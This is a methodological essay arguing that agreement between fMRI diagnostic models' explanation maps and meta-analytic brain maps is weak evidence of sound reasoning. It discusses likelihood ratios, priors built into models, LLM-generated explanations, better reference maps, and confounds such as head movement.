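When an explanation map resembles the literature, researchers often conclude that the model works for the right reasons. *A Brain Graph Foundation Model* (2025) reports that its network gave high attention to frontal and temporal regions familiar from psychiatric research, and concludes that the network captures patterns related to the disorder "rather than relying on noise or dataset-specific artifacts". *BriGHT* draws a similar conclusion from a model's ten most important regions, and adds that they correspond to maps based on NeuroQuery. *Edge-centric Brain Transformer* (2026) warns that its regions aren't definitive biomarkers, but still takes their consistency with earlier findings as a sign that the model captures meaningful information about the brain.

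The argument behind these conclusions has three premises:

1. The reference map shows where the condition appears in the brain.
2. The explanation map shows what the model used.
3. The two maps agree.

Agreement between a model's attention map and a Neurosynth map doesn't show that the model used the right evidence, even if both maps are accurate and the agreement isn't due to chance. Suppose a network recognises ADHD from head movement, and the movement mostly disturbs the signal in frontal regions that really do work differently in ADHD. Both maps would be accurate and they would agree, but the network would be detecting movement. There are also reasons to doubt each of these conditions, since Neurosynth records what papers report, saliency methods disagree about the same network, and smooth maps often correlate by chance.

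The argument needs a fourth premise, which is that a model using the wrong evidence would probably not have produced a matching map.

### How far a match should change a belief

Call a model sound if it relies on brain activity related to the condition, and unsound if it relies on anything else. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds(sound | match) = odds(sound) × P(match | sound) / P(match | unsound)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the same as the Bayes factor in reverse inference. The table starts from even odds, meaning a 50% chance that the model is sound before anyone compares the maps.

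| Sound models that match | Unsound models that match | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being sound after a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% | 33% |
| 70% | 10% | 7 | 88% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% | Never happens |

If 80% of sound models and 60% of unsound models match the meta-analytic map, a match is very weak evidence that a model is sound. A mismatch is stronger evidence that it is unsound. If the rates are 70% and 10%, fewer sound models match, but a match is much stronger evidence because unsound models rarely produce one. If every model matches, the comparison provides no evidence about whether a model is sound.

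The probability that a matching model is sound also depends on how common sound models are. If one model in five is sound, a match raises the probability from 20% to 64% when 70% of sound models and 10% of unsound models match. With match rates of 80% and 60%, it rises only to 25%.

A spin test estimates how often a randomly rotated map would match the meta-analytic map, not how often an unsound model's map would. An unsound model's map isn't random, because it comes from real brain data, and both the model's design and the analyst may favour the expected regions. A correlation can therefore pass the spin test easily and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

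Researchers could estimate how often an unsound model's attention map matches the "ADHD" map by building unsound models on purpose. For example, they could train the same network many times to predict head movement or scanner site, and count the matches.

### When the input supplies the match

Some saliency methods, including InputXGradient and integrated gradients, multiply the model's gradients by the input. If the people in the scanner were looking at faces, that input already resembles the "face" map. A network with the same average gradient at every voxel would produce a saliency map that copies the scan, and it would match the meta-analytic map exactly as well as the scan does.

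SLIM-Brain is a more extreme case because, according to the appendix, Wang and colleagues used Neurosynth's "ADHD" map itself as the input. If m is that map, integrated gradients with a zero reference give voxel n the score

r_n = (m_n − 0) ∫₀¹ ∂f(αm) / ∂x_n dα = m_n ḡ_n

where ḡ_n is the average gradient at that voxel on the way from zero to the map. The network supplies ḡ_n and Neurosynth supplies m_n.

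The resulting overlap can be large even if the network has learned nothing. Suppose the Neurosynth map is 1 in a tenth of the voxels and 0 elsewhere, and the average gradients are random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. The scores will correlate with the map at about 0.78 if the researcher ignores their signs, but at zero on average if the signs are kept. If the researcher keeps the top 5% of voxels by absolute score, all of them will lie inside the map and the Dice overlap will be 0.67, compared with about 0.07 for voxels chosen at random.

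The same procedure could provide a real test if the researchers examined the network's output instead of the overlap. Integrated gradients add up to f(m) − f(0), the total change in output that the map causes. Wang and colleagues could feed in the maps for many terms and check whether the "ADHD" map shifts the output towards a diagnosis of ADHD more than the "pain" or "music" maps do. This would still be an odd test, because SLIM-Brain takes 40 volumes in sequence and a Neurosynth map is a single image with no time course.

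Wang and colleagues asked whether the network's representations were neurobiologically meaningful, and came to the fairly modest conclusion that the learned features "align with established neurobiological patterns". The regions they listed included the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate and the striatum, all of which other researchers have linked to ADHD. Wang and colleagues didn't claim that this overlap validated SLIM-Brain as a diagnostic tool. However, they also described the result as evidence "directly from raw fMRI inputs", which is hard to reconcile with an input from Neurosynth.

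The main text mentions attention maps that Wang and colleagues projected from the network's tokens back to voxels, so the published figure may instead have come from real scans, by a procedure the appendix doesn't describe. In that case the overlap would not be built in, though it would still be unquantified.

Two other details make the comparison difficult to interpret. The appendix refers to "the pre-trained model", and SLIM-Brain's pre-training used no diagnostic labels. If Wang and colleagues computed the map before adapting the network to ADHD, the map can't explain an ADHD diagnosis. It is also unclear which Neurosynth map they used. They name the uniformity test but describe a comparison with the rate across the whole database, which is closer to the association test.

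SLIM-Brain also learned little about ADHD that its map could explain. Of the 938 people in the ADHD data, 582 were healthy controls, so always answering "control" would be right 62% of the time, close to SLIM-Brain's 63.5%. SLIM-Brain had probably learned something, because in a related experiment its weighted F1 score, which takes both groups into account, was 61%, while always answering "control" would score about 48%. But when a network's accuracy is this close to that of a constant answer, readers have reason to question where a close match between its map and the literature came from.

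### Priors in the design

Researchers can also build the expected regions into the model, most simply by removing all the others. *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* describes classifiers that detect when people are thinking about their own or someone else's mind. Some used the whole brain, while others used only one of ten regions from Neurosynth's "mentalizing" map, which summarises 151 studies. This is a good test of whether activity in a single region is enough. But any explanation map from the regional classifiers must lie inside the Neurosynth map, so only the whole-brain classifiers could have highlighted regions outside it.

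#### Hiding chosen regions during training

A weaker kind of guidance affects only the training task. Doodipala, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Region-Aware Reconstruction Strategy for Pre-training fMRI Foundation Model*, trained a network to reconstruct a hidden part of each scan, a common way to learn from unlabelled scans. They hid a whole anatomical region, such as the frontal lobe, instead of random patches. They then trained a classifier for ADHD on top of the network. Its accuracy was at most 63.8% after random hiding, and about 68% when the hidden region was the cerebellum or the limbic regions. Doodipala and colleagues described this as consistent with earlier research that implicates both in ADHD.

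The result is weaker than it looks. They set aside a tenth of their 973 participants for testing, so the gain amounts to about four people. The three smallest hidden areas also gave the three best accuracies:

| Hidden region | Share of the brain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subcortical structures | 3.9% | 67.0% |
| Limbic regions | 6.8% | 68.1% |
| Cerebellum | 13.1% | 68.1% |
| Occipital lobe | 14.2% | 64.9% |
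| Temporal lobe | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| Parietal lobe | 16.7% | 64.9% |
| Frontal lobe | 29.1% | 66.0% |

The ranking may therefore reflect how much of the brain was hidden rather than anything about ADHD. Random hiding was also at a disadvantage because some of the hidden patches fell on empty space around the head. If the frontal lobe had ranked first, researchers could have called that consistent with the literature too, since many studies link it to ADHD.

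#### Attention built from group differences

In some models the attention map is part of the diagnosis. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Atlas-Guided Generative Counterfactual Attention for Explainable Cognitive Decline Diagnosis Using Multimodal Connectomes*, developed GCAN to recognise early stages of cognitive decline. In its simpler form, it works from a table of how strongly each pair of brain regions fluctuates together:

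1. A generator receives one person's table, for example a healthy person's, along with the average table for people with mild cognitive impairment.
2. It produces a version of the person's table that a separate classifier should label as impaired.
3. The new table minus the original is the attention map.
4. GCAN multiplies the input tables by attention maps of this kind, and a diagnostic classifier works from the result.

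If a connection averages 0.5 in healthy people and 0.3 in people with impairment, its attention score will tend to be around −0.2. The map therefore probably largely reflects the difference between the two group averages, which anyone could compute without a diagnostic classifier. Published studies report similar group differences, so the map is likely to agree with them whatever the classifier does. The generator also processes connections network by network, following a brain atlas, which makes it easier for the results to resemble known networks.

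Shen and colleagues report that GCAN finds biologically plausible networks. Unlike an explanation computed afterwards, GCAN's attention map affects the diagnosis, because the classifier receives tables multiplied by the map. But the map doesn't show which of the highlighted connections the classifier used.

#### Rewarding agreement

The most direct method is to reward the network for matching a meta-analytic map. Xia, Chan and Rajapakse (2025), in *Meta-analysis guided multi-task graph transformer network for diagnosis of neurological disease*, did this with 470 studies from BrainMap. Their network diagnoses schizophrenia or ADHD and also predicts a cognitive score. For each condition, they estimated how strongly the studies associated each of 264 regions with it, kept the 27 highest values and set the rest to zero. The network's saliency weights also had only 27 regions above zero. During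 training, the network minimised

L = L_diagnosis + L_cognition + λ Σ (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between a person's saliency weights and the reference map. The sum runs over people and over both tasks, and λ sets how much agreement matters.

After training, Xia and colleagues compared the saliency weights with the same reference maps. The correlation was 0.62 for schizophrenia and 0.53 for ADHD, both with p < 0.001. They wrote that the correlations validated the constraint, which is fair if it means that the penalty worked. They also took the correlations as a sign that the model can learn general biomarkers consistent with hundreds of studies, but the model was trained toward those studies' results. A conference reviewer of the paper nevertheless cited the correlations in calling the clinical interpretability of the results "very strong".

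If the values above zero are similar in size, a correlation of 0.53 means the two maps share about 16 of their 27 regions, compared with about 3 by chance. The other 11 may be more interesting, because any that stay prominent in run after run despite the penalty have support from the scans but not from the literature.

Neurosynth can also supply the prior, and researchers have built information from it into a graph transformer for diagnosis. Comparing such a model's attention map with Neurosynth belongs in or near the last row of the likelihood table.

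### Choices made by the analyst

Even if the model and the saliency method contain no prior, the analyst usually knows what the result should look like. Suppose a sound model has a 70% chance of matching in any one comparison and an unsound model has a 10% chance. The analyst tries two terms at three thresholds and reports the best of the six results. If the six comparisons were independent, the unsound model would match at least once 47% of the time, and the sound one almost always. The likelihood ratio would drop from 7 to about 2, so a match would raise the probability that the model is sound from 50% to only 68%, instead of 88%. Real comparisons overlap, so the evidence would weaken less than this, but it would still weaken.

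An analyst can have far more than two terms to choose from. *Cortical morphological markers in children with autism*, a study of brain structure, correlated its results with about 3,300 Neurosynth terms and reported the ten functional terms with the highest positive correlations. *Neurocognitive patterns dissociating semantic processing from executive control* describes removing 25 of 50 Neurosynth topics because they captured no coherent mental function. Neither study was validating a network, and both filters are reasonable. But an analyst who applies such a filter after seeing the ranking can remove inconvenient matches along with meaningless ones, and statistical corrections for testing many terms don't account for that choice.

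One remedy is to use a list of terms that someone else chose. *General anaesthesia decreases the uniqueness of brain functional connectivity* took its 123 terms from the Cognitive Atlas, a public catalogue of concepts in cognitive science, to avoid selection bias. The people who compiled the catalogue had never seen the paper's brain map.

A long list of reference regions makes chance agreement more likely, just as extra terms do. *Information Bottleneck-Guided Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Interpretable Neurodevelopmental Disorder Diagnosis* (2025) lists 45 reference regions for autism and 42 for ADHD, and names seven regions that mattered most to its model for ADHD. In an atlas of 116 regions, a common size, the ADHD list would cover more than a third of the regions. Seven regions picked at random would then include two or three from the list on average, and at least one 96% of the time.

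The last choice is how to interpret the regions. The same paper connects the amygdala with the emotional difficulties of ADHD, and the precuneus and posterior cingulate with the default mode network, a set of regions most active when people are not busy with a task. It concludes that all seven regions correlate strongly with the core symptoms. One of them is the calcarine cortex, the brain's first visual area, which few people would have predicted. *SIM* treats its correlations with Neurosynth topics as confirmation that each attention head specialises, but it did not predict a topic for any head, so it is hard to see which correlations would have counted against that conclusion.

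To test such explanations blind, researchers could mix the model's top regions with randomly chosen ones and ask specialists to explain how each relates to ADHD. If other specialists found the explanations for the random regions just as convincing, such explanations would add nothing to the evidence.

### Explanations that language models write or check

Large language models are trained on much of the neuroimaging literature, so they can supply both the prior knowledge that guides an fMRI model and the interpretation of its results. *Exploring Subnetwork Interactions in Heterogeneous Brain Network via Prior-Informed Graph Learning* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to guide KD-Brain, a transformer that diagnoses autism, bipolar disorder and depression. KD-Brain divides the brain into three networks: the default mode network, the salience network (which detects important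 events) and the central executive network (which supports planning and control).

Prior knowledge enters KD-Brain in two places. Written descriptions of each network's role in the disorder become part of the attention queries. GPT-4 also estimates how strongly each network should interact with the others, and training penalises attention that differs from these estimates:

L = L_diagnosis + β Σ P log(P / A)

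Here P is GPT-4's estimate, A is the model's attention weight, and the sum is over all pairs of networks. If GPT-4's estimates for the three networks are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the model's attention weights are each one third, the penalty is 0.20. The penalty is zero when the weights equal the estimates.

For autism, one description says the default mode network is important for social thinking and often poorly connected. After training, one of the strongest pathways ran from the default mode network to the executive network and back. Liu and colleagues interpret this as internal thought interfering with attention to other people, and regard the model's patterns as consistent with neuroscientific consensus. But the model was given a version of that consensus before it processed any scans. Liu and colleagues also note that GPT-4 and another language model, DeepSeek-R1, ranked the interactions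 in the same order. The two models learned from much of the same literature, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Prior knowledge can also enter less directly, through text written by a language model. In *BLEG*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-V3 describe each person's brain connections from a prompt that included the names of the regions, the dataset and the possible diagnoses. They then trained a smaller language model and a graph network on the descriptions together with the scans. No loss term uses a meta-analytic map, but a language model prompted with both "amygdala" and "depression" can write what the literature would lead anyone to expect. If the graph network later gives weight to the amygdala, that emphasis may have come from the text.

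#### Brain AI Scientist

Zhao, Gu and Fang (2026), in *Brain AI Scientist*, go further and make published support a condition for keeping a finding. Their system uses several language-model agents to turn a patient's scan and clinical record into a report with possible biomarkers and treatments. In their main example, a boy with autism, it worked as follows:

1. The scan analysis found reduced connectivity in two large networks, the dorsal attention network and the frontoparietal network.
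2. One agent proposed 37 more specific regions that might be involved.
3. Another agent searched the literature for each region and kept the 26 that it judged to have support.
4. The system proposed biomarkers for those regions, such as weaker connections between two areas, and checked them in the same way. It kept 65, with support from 90 papers.
5. It then searched for treatments and for ways to test whether each one suited the patient.

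The scan supplied the two networks, and the language model and the literature supplied the finer detail. Step 3 would have removed an unusual region in the boy's brain if nobody had written about it, but could have kept a normal region with good published support. When the evidence was insufficient, the agent could search again up to three times, which made support easier to find. Agreement between the final report and the literature is therefore certain and has a likelihood ratio of 1.

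The report's table links two treatments, both forms of neurofeedback (training people to control a display of their own brain activity), to biomarkers and mechanisms. But under patient-specific evidence, the table lists both as "Not specified; requires clinician review".

Zhao and colleagues tested Brain AI Scientist on 17 people with autism and compared its reports with those of GPT-3.5, a much older language model. Brain AI Scientist did best overall on a score they had developed themselves. Its largest gains included evidence grounding, which a system that searches the literature should be good at. The score doesn't measure whether the named regions were abnormal in the patient. Its reports also differed more between patients than GPT-3.5's did, which suggests that it used some individual information, though that information could have come from the clinical record.

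They acknowledge most of these limits. They present the output as hypotheses for a clinician to consider, and say that a claim can be traceable to its sources and still be wrong, since the literature may be incomplete or biased. They also don't claim to explain how a neural network reached a diagnosis. A reader could still mistake 90 papers for 90 pieces of evidence about this patient, although the papers studied other people.

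### What counts as evidence once the prior is built in

Developers can reply that prior knowledge makes models better, and that a more accurate model matters more than an independent map. The survey *Graph Neural Networks for Brain Graph Learning* (2024) recommended building established neuroscience into models, especially for interpreting disorders. Clinical datasets are small, so a network trained without this knowledge can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Xia and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly when they removed the BrainMap penalty. They suggest that the penalty keeps the network from relying on shortcuts.

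The results for KD-Brain are mixed:

| Version of KD-Brain | Autism | Bipolar disorder | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both priors | 78.7% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| Without the written descriptions | 73.4% | 72.7% | 69.6% |
| Without the penalty | 74.0% | 74.0% | 70.7% |

Both priors seem to help with autism, although the data came from only 172 people. For depression, the version without the penalty did slightly better, but all the differences are within the variation between runs.

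Accuracy on new people is a good defence of using priors, because no penalty on the attention map can guarantee it. But while this accuracy is evidence that the model predicts well, it doesn't establish that the model predicts for the reason shown on the map. A penalty on saliency weights controls which regions the network weights most heavily, and the network can still pick up head movement from those regions.

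Controls with a false prior would test whether accuracy improves because of the knowledge in the prior or because any constraint helps. Xia and colleagues could train their model to match a smooth random map, or train the ADHD model on the schizophrenia map. Liu and colleagues could give each brain network the description of a different one. If accuracy rose as much as it did with the real prior, the prior's content would not be the cause.

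Another test is to withhold part of the reference map. A developer could apply the penalty only to regions in the frontal and temporal lobes, then check whether the saliency weights also match the literature in the parietal lobe and the cerebellum. Withholding whole lobes is better than withholding scattered regions, because a withheld region next to a penalised one would match just by being similar to it. The penalty does not guarantee a match in the withheld areas, so a match there would be some evidence that the agreement comes from the model's reasoning, provided that networks trained on shuffled labels rarely achieve it.

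For systems with a language model, the simplest control is to hide the names of brain regions. Dong and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy on ADHD to 69.4%, from 66.7% with a basic graph network. If they replaced "amygdala" with "region 41" in every prompt and the gain remained, it couldn't have come from what the language model had read about the amygdala. Brain AI Scientist needs a different control, in which the clinical record stays the same but the scan comes from someone else. If the system still retained nearly the same regions, the scan would have contributed little to the report.

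Fixing the term and threshold in advance limits the analyst's choices but does not remove a prior built into the model. The best test of such a model uses a different kind of evidence from the studies behind the prior. For example, a model trained to match fMRI findings on depression might highlight a region that no depression study in BrainMap reports. If stimulating that region relieved symptoms in a trial, the result would support the model in a way that another match with BrainMap could not.

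## What the comparison means when the label is a diagnosis

A meta-analytic map for "face" summarises how brains respond to faces on a screen. Depression and ADHD don't appear at a particular moment in a scan. Clinicians diagnose them after asking about weeks or years of a person's life, and researchers look for signs of them by comparing people with and without the diagnosis. A reference map for a diagnosis should therefore show differences between these groups, which Neurosynth's maps mostly don't.

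### What a diagnostic term collects

Neurosynth tags a paper with "depression" because the paper uses the word, regardless of what its experiment compared. Suppose a study shows sad faces to 20 patients and 20 healthy people. One table lists 30 places where both groups respond to the faces, and another lists 3 places where the groups differ. Neurosynth collects all 33 coordinates, so most of what the study adds to the "depression" map is where people respond to faces, with or without depression. Neurosynth also doesn't record the direction of any effect, so the map can't show whether patients responded more or less than healthy people at the other 3.

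The association test doesn't correct for differences in the tasks researchers choose. Suppose 60% of depression papers use emotional tasks, compared with 15% of other papers, and that 40% of papers with emotional tasks report the amygdala, while 10% of papers without them do. Then 28% of depression papers will report the amygdala, compared with 14.5% of other papers. The association map will highlight the amygdala even if it works identically in patients and controls. An "ADHD" map also partly reflects the choice of tasks, since researchers who study ADHD favour tests of attention and self-control.

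Many diagnostic models also use resting scans, while most coordinates in the reference map come from tasks. The comparison of SLIM-Brain with Neurosynth's "ADHD" map had this mismatch. It matters because a region can respond normally during a task and still have unusual connections at rest.

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Hierarchical Brain Dysfunction in Major Depressive Disorder*, used Neurosynth more safely. They scanned 100 people with depression and 77 without, and measured how closely activity in each region follows the brain's physical wiring. They then separated the group differences into a map of increases and a map of decreases, and looked up which Neurosynth topics each map resembled. The group differences came from their own scans, and Neurosynth only described what the affected regions usually do. That description can suggest which abilities to test in patients,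 but it isn't evidence that those abilities are impaired.

### Better reference maps

A meta-analysis of patient-control differences is a closer reference for a diagnostic model. In *Altered Brain Activity in Unipolar Depression Revisited*, Müller, Cieslik and colleagues (2017) included only studies that searched the whole brain for differences between healthy adults and adults who were depressed at the time. A study that examines just the amygdala can report differences only there, so including many such studies makes the regions that researchers choose most often look consistently different in patients. Of the 149 studies they identified, 57 qualified.

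Müller and colleagues left out resting scans, so their analysis suits a model that takes task scans as input. A model that takes resting scans needs to be compared with a resting-state meta-analysis, but these rarely cover connectivity well. *Multimodal Abnormalities of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder* (2020) excluded 36 connectivity studies, most of them because they had sampled only selected regions. Connectivity is also hard to record as a list of peak coordinates, because each connection joins two places.

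Large consortium analyses avoid this problem by pooling participants' scans instead of published peaks. Javaheripour, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Altered resting-state functional connectome in major depressive disorder*, did this for depression with data from the PsyMRI consortium. Researchers can then process all the scans the same way and estimate the size and direction of every difference, including the small ones. This is probably the best kind of reference for a model that takes connectivity as input, provided the reference doesn't include the model's training scans.

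None of these references shows whether a difference is specific to one diagnosis. *Identification of a Diagnosis-Selective Neurobiological Substrate for Bipolar Disorder, Major Depressive Disorder* describes a way to estimate this specificity for grey matter loss. At each voxel, the method compares how well the finding fits the disorder of interest with how well it fits all the others, and converts this Bayes factor into a probability. The conversion assumes a prior of 50% for the disorder of interest and 50% for all the others together. Neurosynth's inflated probabilities for pain also assume a 50% prior.

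### How far the clinical literature converges

A better reference helps only if the studies behind it agree. Müller and colleagues looked for agreement among 57 depression studies, which contained 99 experiments (34 with cognitive tasks and 65 with emotional ones) and 1,058 patients. They ran 16 ALE meta-analyses, grouping the experiments by task and by whether patients showed more or less activity than controls, and found no location where the experiments converged more than chance would predict. The result was the same when they kept only unmedicated patients or only patients without a second diagnosis.

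Earlier meta-analyses had found regions, but had hardly any in common. Müller and colleagues suspect that problems with the methods explain the differences. Some of those analyses had included studies that examined only selected regions, and most had used a statistical correction that allows too many false positives. Some had included so few experiments that a single one could produce a cluster.

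Depression may still change brain activity despite the null result. The studies averaged about 19 patients. If patients and controls truly differed by 0.3 standard deviations at some voxel, a study with 19 people in each group would have less than a 2% chance of detecting the difference at a threshold of p < 0.001. About one of 57 such studies would report it. Small differences, or differences that vary from patient to patient, would produce the scatter that Müller and colleagues found.

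Later work has added candidate regions but has not settled the question. *Multimodal Abnormalities of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder* covers 2,928 patients in 152 experiments on brain structure and resting activity. Its separate analyses of tissue loss, raised activity and lowered activity found no convergence. When the paper combined these categories, it found convergence in parts of the hippocampus, amygdala, putamen and subgenual cingulate cortex (low on the inner surface of the frontal lobe). The combined analysis has more data but ignores the direction of change, so a model's map that highlighted the amygdala would match it whether the model had detected too much activity there or too little.

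Smaller meta-analyses name different places:

- *Altered Resting-State Functional Activity in Medication-Naive Patients With First-Episode Major Depression Disorder* pools 12 studies of 313 patients and reports raised activity in areas that include the left parahippocampal gyrus.
- *Conjoint and dissociated structural and functional abnormalities in first-episode drug-naive patients* reports changes in both structure and activity in the left orbitofrontal cortex and the right supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements.
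- *Toward literature-based feature selection for diagnostic classification* lists the left temporal lobe, insula, precuneus, thalamus and several others. Just four groups of participants contributed to each of its first two clusters.

The last of these aims to help developers choose features for diagnostic classifiers. A classifier built this way will match the literature because its features were chosen from it.

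Mavar, Lee and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *A working model linking the psychopathology and pathophysiology of major depressive disorder*. They reviewed existing meta-analyses and sorted the findings by large-scale network instead of exact location. They report that in depression, resting activity is lower in the networks for movement, touch and vision, and higher in the salience network. Activity in the default mode network is lower early in the illness and higher once it becomes chronic. Sorting by network could reconcile the scattered peaks, since two studies that report different locations may both have found a change in the same network.

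The pattern is a weak test of a model, though. These networks cover well over half of the cortex, so a region picked at random would probably fall inside one of them. A difference in either direction in the default mode network counts as a match unless the researcher knows how long the patients have been ill. The review also inherits any errors in the meta-analyses it combines.

#### Convergence through a standard map of connections

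Another way to find agreement is to look at what the scattered locations connect to. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* describes how lesion network mapping does this. Researchers use a map of connections from healthy people to find which network each patient's brain damage belongs to, then combine the networks of all patients with the same condition. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* applies the idea to depression. Patients differed markedly in where they had unusually little grey matter, but those places were connected to a common circuit in a group of 105 patients and again in a group of 1,265.

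Such a circuit would be an attractive reference for a diagnostic model, but researchers disagree about whether the method works. According to VU Amsterdam, a team led by Martijn van den Heuvel reanalysed several studies and found almost identical networks whatever the disorder. Even randomly generated locations led to the same general patterns, because the method repeatedly samples the same standard map of connections. The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* reports the opposing view of Siddiqi, who has co-authored more than 30 papers that use the method. He doubted it at first, but says its results remained specific to each condition however hard he tried to make it fail.

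Anyone who compares an explanation map with a depression circuit can also compare it with a circuit built from random locations. If the map fits both equally well, the match is not specific to depression.

#### Other diagnoses

Other diagnoses have the same problem. *Multimodal Abnormalities of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder* summarises four earlier meta-analyses, each covering several disorders. One drew on 2,002 grey-matter studies of 43 disorders, including ADHD and autism, and found changes that many disorders share but none specific to a single diagnosis. Another, with 537 task studies, found that diagnosis did not affect where the reported differences were. A model's map could therefore match an excellent reference map for depression and match one for schizophrenia just as well.

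### What "clinically plausible" can mean

Calling an attention map plausible is somewhat informative when the task is face recognition, because most neuroscientists would expect the map to highlight the fusiform gyrus. For depression, the meta-analyses above link the disorder to regions in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes and to several deeper structures. If "clinically plausible" means that some study has linked the highlighted region to the disorder, almost any map will qualify.

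The comparison means more if researchers make a prediction beforehand that the map could contradict. For example, they could predict that a model of chronic depression will rely on raised activity in the default mode network, and name the meta-analysis behind the prediction. To check that the activity is raised, they would need both a signed explanation map and the direction of the change in the scans themselves, because a positive score can come from either high or low activity.

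Checking plausibility can also help rule out some attention maps, even without a settled map of depression. An attention map that concentrates on the edge of the brain or its fluid-filled cavities suggests head movement or other noise. But an unfamiliar region in the cortex gives little reason for suspicion, because the evidence linking the familiar regions to depression is so weak.

### Visual cortex in an autism model

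Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, took more care than most by testing seven saliency methods before interpreting any map. They used resting scans of 408 people with autism and 476 without, from 17 sites in the public ABIDE I collection. For each person, they correlated the signals of every pair of 116 brain regions, which gives 6,670 connections, and kept 1,000 of these. A small network condensed the 1,000 values to 100 and then predicted the diagnosis with 98.2% accuracy.

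To compare the saliency methods, they used a procedure called remove and retrain (ROAR):

1. Rank the connections by the scores from one method.
2. Set the top-ranked share of them to zero, meaning no correlation.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered data and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares, from 1% up to 99%.

ROAR removes the connections that a method ranks as most important, then retrains the network. The faster accuracy falls as more connections are removed, the better the method has found the informative ones. Retraining avoids a weakness of ordinary occlusion, which tests a network on data unlike its training data. But if another connection carries the same information as the one removed, the new network can use it instead and lose no accuracy. The method then scores poorly even if it correctly identified what the original network used. ROAR therefore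 measures which information a new network can't replace, which may differ from what the original network used.

Integrated gradients produced the steepest fall, and DeepLift and two related methods also did well. LIME, which alters the input at random and fits a simple model to the changes in output, was hardly better than a random ranking. Integrated gradients and DeepLift were also among the better methods in the occlusion test of Thomas, Ré and Poldrack. However, Vidya and colleagues point out that integrated gradients did about as badly as a random ranking in the original ROAR study, which used photographs. The best method for one kind of data may therefore not be the best for another.

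Vidya and colleagues then used integrated gradients to count how often each region appeared among the most important connections in each of three versions of the data, which came from different processing pipelines. The calcarine sulcus, where the primary visual cortex lies, came first in all three. The cuneus, which contains parts of the primary and secondary visual cortex, was also on every list, as was the angular gyrus, which has a role in language. The finding therefore held across the three pipelines, but this doesn't show that it would recur in other people, because all three started from the same scans.

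#### The link to earlier findings

Vidya and colleagues related the visual regions to earlier research on autism. A study of gene activity had found that the primary visual cortex was the most abnormal area in autism. Other studies had reported difficulty in perceiving motion, unusual brain rhythms in the visual cortex, and weaker connections between the brainstem and the cuneus in autistic people than in their non-autistic twins. Vidya and colleagues concluded that their model had captured markers of autism rather than artefacts of the dataset.

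The gene study is the best part of this argument, because head movement and scanner differences can't affect measurements of gene activity. The rest is less persuasive, because Vidya and colleagues' introduction also lists the frontal cortex, temporal cortex, amygdala and cerebellum as key regions in autism, so a map of any of these would have found support too. They also explain the low ranking of frontal areas by noting that a resting scan requires no planning. If the literature can explain both the regions that appear and those that don't, comparing the map with it can't provide evidence against the model.

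#### The accuracy of 98.2%

The accuracy itself needs an explanation, since Vidya and colleagues write that deep networks given all the connections had peaked at 66.8% in earlier work. They reduced the 6,670 connections to 1,000 by repeatedly training a linear classifier on the diagnoses and discarding the least useful connections. They describe this as part of preparing the data and don't say whether they repeated the selection within each training fold. If they selected the connections once, using all participants, the test participants' diagnoses helped choose the features.

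That kind of leak can produce very high accuracy even when the data contain no real signal. Suppose all 6,670 values were independent random noise. A researcher who kept the 1,000 that best separated all 884 people by label, and only then cross-validated a simple linear classifier, would get an accuracy of about 93%. Real connections overlap in what they measure, which would lower the figure. If such a leak occurred, the map partly shows which connections happened to fit the labels of these 884 people. The three pipelines would tend to produce the same chance matches because they use data from the same people.

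### Arguing from regions and warning against it

*Rhamba*'s maps for ADHD highlighted the default mode network and regions involved in vision, memory and emotion. *Rhamba* relates this to a meta-analysis of 20 resting-state studies, with 944 patients and 1,121 controls, which found weaker connectivity within the core of the default mode network. This is a much better reference than Neurosynth's "ADHD" map, because it compares patients with controls at rest. But *Rhamba*'s maps contain squared scores for regions, so they can't show whether the model detected weaker connectivity, or anything about connectivity.

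The region names are also uncertain. The overlap between a participant's brain and the standard template averaged only 0.62 in the ADHD data, compared with 0.94 in the schizophrenia data. During pre-training, the developers excluded anyone whose overlap was 0.85 or less, but they kept everyone for the ADHD task to make it realistic. In their discussion, they therefore warn against treating the regional patterns as biomarkers (measurable signs of a disorder).

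*NeuroAlign* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2026) repeats that warning throughout, even in the captions. Its model detects mild cognitive impairment from fMRI and from diffusion MRI, which measures the brain's wiring. The paper describes the highlighted patterns as "model-derived attributions rather than validated clinical or causal biomarkers".

Their own results show why the caution is necessary. One of the model's four inputs records how connectivity changes during the scan. When a model used only this input, the map emphasised the cerebellum and the insula. When the model also had the other three inputs, the map for the same data emphasised the posterior cingulate, precuneus and angular gyrus, all in the default mode network. The patients' brains were the same in both cases, so the maps differed because the model had changed. Many readers would still find the second map more plausible, since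 research on Alzheimer's disease often implicates the default mode network.

### When the model and the literature share a mistake

A model's map and a reference map can agree because the same confound affected both. A spin test can't detect this problem because the correlation is real, as it is when the maps share a gradient.

People with autism or ADHD tend to move more in the scanner than controls do. Movement usually makes nearby regions look more strongly connected and distant regions less so. Vidya and colleagues describe the same pattern, too much local connectivity and too little over long distances, as the typical finding in autism research. Some of that difference may be real, but a model that detected movement would match the finding either way.

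When Vidya and colleagues excluded people whose head moved by more than 0.2 millimetres on average from one volume to the next, accuracy rose from 91% to 98.2%. This is some evidence that the model was not simply relying on head movement, since the exclusion should have made movement much less useful as a clue. The groups could still differ in movement below the cut-off. Predicting the diagnosis of the remaining 884 people from their movement alone would test this directly.

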